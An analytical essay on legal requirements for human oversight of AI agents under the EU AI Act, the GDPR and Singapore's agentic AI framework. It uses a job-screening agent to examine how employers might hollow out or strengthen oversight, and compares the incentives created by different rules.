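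The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell job applicants that it is using AI. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. But the European Commission's *Article 26* leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so the law does not set a number of overseers or a minimum time per case.

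Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work. For other high-risk systems, a company can replace approval with escalation or monitoring if that is adequate for the risk.

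### The new timetable

None of these duties applies yet. Those for hiring and other listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

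A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 could therefore avoid compliance costs that a rival launching in January 2028 must pay. Developers of agents often replace the underlying language model, so this advantage may be short-lived if a replacement counts as a significant change.

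Under the same law, the Act's requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, such as factory robots. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by August 2028.

### An agent that screens job applicants

Suppose a supermarket chain uses an agent to screen 10,000 job applications a month. The agent reads each application, checks food-safety certificates with an outside registry and gives the applicant a score. It invites the strongest applicants to an interview and rejects the weakest. The agent retries if the registry does not respond, and it leaves unclear applications to a recruiter.

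This agent is high-risk because the Act lists systems that filter applications and evaluate candidates (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The chain could not avoid this classification by having a recruiter make the final decision. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a tool that materially influences a hiring decision may be high-risk even if a person makes the decision (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*).

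The chain now looks for ways to spend less on recruiters. No authority has applied these duties yet, so the results below are likely readings of the law:

| Change | Likely result under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| The agent retries certificate checks without asking | Lawful |
| Recruiters review a sample of rejections instead of all of them | Lawful if this is adequate for the risk and the provider's instructions allow it |
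| A second AI model approves rejections while recruiters monitor both | Lawful on the same conditions |
| A second AI model replaces the recruiters entirely | Breach, because people must oversee the system |
| Recruiters can no longer reverse a rejection | Breach |
| The agent pauses itself after a fault, and nobody else can stop it | Breach |
| A shop manager with no training or spare time takes over the oversight | Breach |

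The provider is responsible if its product lacks an override or a stop control, and the chain is responsible if it disables one or assigns unsuitable people to oversee the product.

A lawful retry can still lead to a breach. Suppose the certificate registry is down for a day, and after five attempts the agent records each applicant's certificate as missing. Qualified applicants lose points, and the agent rejects some of them. Article 14 requires that the recruiters be able to detect this fault, but they can't if they see only the final scores.

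Deferring to a recruiter raises a similar problem. The chain might set the agent to reject an unclear application if no recruiter answers within 48 hours. Neither article sets a time limit for answers, but if most deferred applications were rejected unread, the chain would struggle to show that its oversight was adequate.

The stop control also has to leave the system in a safe state. For this agent, that could mean sending no more rejections and keeping applications open past their deadline. A button that stopped the agent but let its queued rejection emails go out would probably not be enough.

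The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, may require more human involvement than the AI Act. With some exceptions, it restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Its preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Reviewing only a sample of rejected job applicants could therefore be lawful under the AI Act and still break the GDPR.

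### Green's criticism

Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, as the GDPR does. Others require that officials be able to override the software, or that their involvement be meaningful. Green concludes that people are often unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Officials may approve whatever the software recommends, and when they do override it, they may be wrong.

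Green also argues that oversight rules make flawed algorithms easier to defend, because an agency can point to the person who checks them. The agency and its supplier can also both avoid responsibility when an algorithm does harm. For example, in 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. The company's method remained secret despite the defendant's objection.

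The supermarket chain could use its recruiters in the same way. A recruiter who confirms 500 rejections in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each, but the chain can tell every applicant that a person reviewed the decision. In Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green describes overseers who have many cases and little time. Some companies do even less. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams often offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight and assume it is enough.

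The experiments on automation complacency support Green's first criticism, though Yan's study suggests that people can oversee an agent reasonably well when the prompts are few and clear. The claim about cover is harder to test, because a researcher would need to know whether an agency would have bought the algorithm without a person to check it.

Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all, and give evidence that any proposed human oversight will work. The public would then review the case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. This would give an agency a reason to test its overseers before it buys the software, while it can still choose a different product or none. Democratic approval has no obvious equivalent for a supermarket, but a regulator could ask a company for the same evidence.

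### A cost that competitors share

Even an imperfect legal duty might protect checks that competition would otherwise remove. Suppose several recruitment agencies screen applications, and a careful two-minute review of each one costs $1 at $30 an hour. An agency that drops the review can charge up to $1 less per application and take clients from the others. The others then have to drop it too, even if all of them would prefer to keep it. If the law requires the review, every agency has the same cost and none gains by dropping it.

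This argument holds only if the law covers the expensive part of the check, the reviewers' time, which the AI Act mostly leaves to the deployer. An agency whose reviewers spend ten seconds on each application pays about $8,300 a year instead of $100,000, though its reviewers may have the same training and power to override as a careful competitor's. The agencies then compete on how quickly their reviewers work.

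The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching these duties. But an agency that rushes the reviews saves about $92,000 a year, so a $1 million fine would deter it only if it expected more than a 9% chance of being fined each year. The exemption for older systems also means competitors will not all bear the same costs.

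The argument that laws can protect human oversight from cost-cutting is strongest for rules that an inspector can check by counting. Where the law requires two people to confirm a biometric match, a company cannot halve the cost by using one, but it can still rush them both.

### Singapore's checkpoints

Singapore's government gives much more detailed advice on where to put intervention points. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced the first version of the framework in January, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes it as a best-practice guide, so a company faces no penalty under the framework for leaving out an intervention point.

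IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) accepts that people cannot continuously oversee every agent at scale. It recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions such as payments, and unusual behaviour such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own checkpoints, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount. For high-risk actions, a company can require the approver to write a justification, which takes longer than clicking a button.

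For the supermarket's agent, this advice is stricter than Article 14. A rejection is arguably a high-stakes decision, and the agent cannot take back the email, so a recruiter should approve each rejection. If no supervisor is reachable, IMDA recommends denying the action by default, which here means not sending the rejection. The application stays open, though someone else may get the job before a recruiter reads it.

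The framework's case studies include a similar product, X0PA's recruitment software, which keeps human checkpoints at shortlisting and final selection. The value of the first checkpoint depends on which applications the recruiter reads. Suppose an agent shortlists 50 of 1,000 applicants and wrongly rejects 20 good ones. A recruiter who reads only the shortlist will find none of the 20. A random sample of 95 applications, a tenth of the 950 rejections, would include two of them on average and would have an 88% chance of including at least one. Reading the sample would take just over three hours at two minutes per application.

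IMDA also recommends tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low override rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, but it can also mean that the agent makes few errors. Recruiters would override 2% of an agent's decisions if it was wrong 2% of the time and they caught every error, or if it was wrong 20% of the time and they caught a tenth of the errors.

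The framework is voluntary, so it does little to reduce what a company saves by removing a human checkpoint. It could have more effect if large customers required suppliers to follow it, because suppliers without the checkpoints would lose contracts.

### Measuring whether oversight works

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses ways to test compliance with Article 14, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether the oversight is effective. A checklist can confirm that the supermarket chain has trained recruiters and an override button, while an experiment can measure how many errors the recruiters correct.

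For example, an auditor could mix 100 invented applications, all wrongly scored, into the recruiters' normal work. The oversight is valuable if the recruiters correct 70 of them, but the training and the button achieve little if they correct only ten. A company that cut its review time to ten seconds would risk failing the test, so it would have a reason to find the cheapest way to catch errors, not just the cheapest way to employ an overseer. Regulators would have to choose a pass mark and repeat the test when the software or the workload changed.

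Other rules would give operators different incentives:

| Rule | What becomes costly for the operator | How it could comply cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 14 and 26 | Having no trained overseer, override or stop control | Give the overseer very little time per case |
| Published intervention rates | A rate that worries customers or regulators | Count fewer events as interventions |
| Minimum staffing | Employing too few people | Hire inexperienced staff |
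| Audits with planted errors | Missing the errors | Teach staff to spot the tests |
| Liability for harm | Harm that victims can prove | Keep few records |

A law requiring companies to publish their intervention rates would remove one objection that robotaxi companies raised when they refused to disclose theirs, because no company would have to reveal its figures while its rivals kept theirs secret. But a company could still lower its rate by having its machines ask for help less often. Minimum staffing rules would stop companies from competing by cutting jobs, but they would also reduce the reward for better software, because a company would have to keep paying the same number of people.

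Liability lets the company choose its own safeguards, but it deters discrimination only if victims can bring successful claims. Suppose one rejection in 50 is discriminatory, and recruiters review every rejection at $1 each and catch 70% of the discriminatory ones. The company then spends about $71 for each one caught. If a court would award $20,000 but only one victim in 1,000 wins a claim, the company expects to pay $20 per discriminatory rejection and saves money by dropping the review. If one victim in 100 wins, it expects to pay $200, and the review is worth keeping.

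Applicants rarely know why a company rejected them. The AI Act will help a little by requiring the company to tell them about the AI system and keep its logs, but it may be free to delete the logs after six months.
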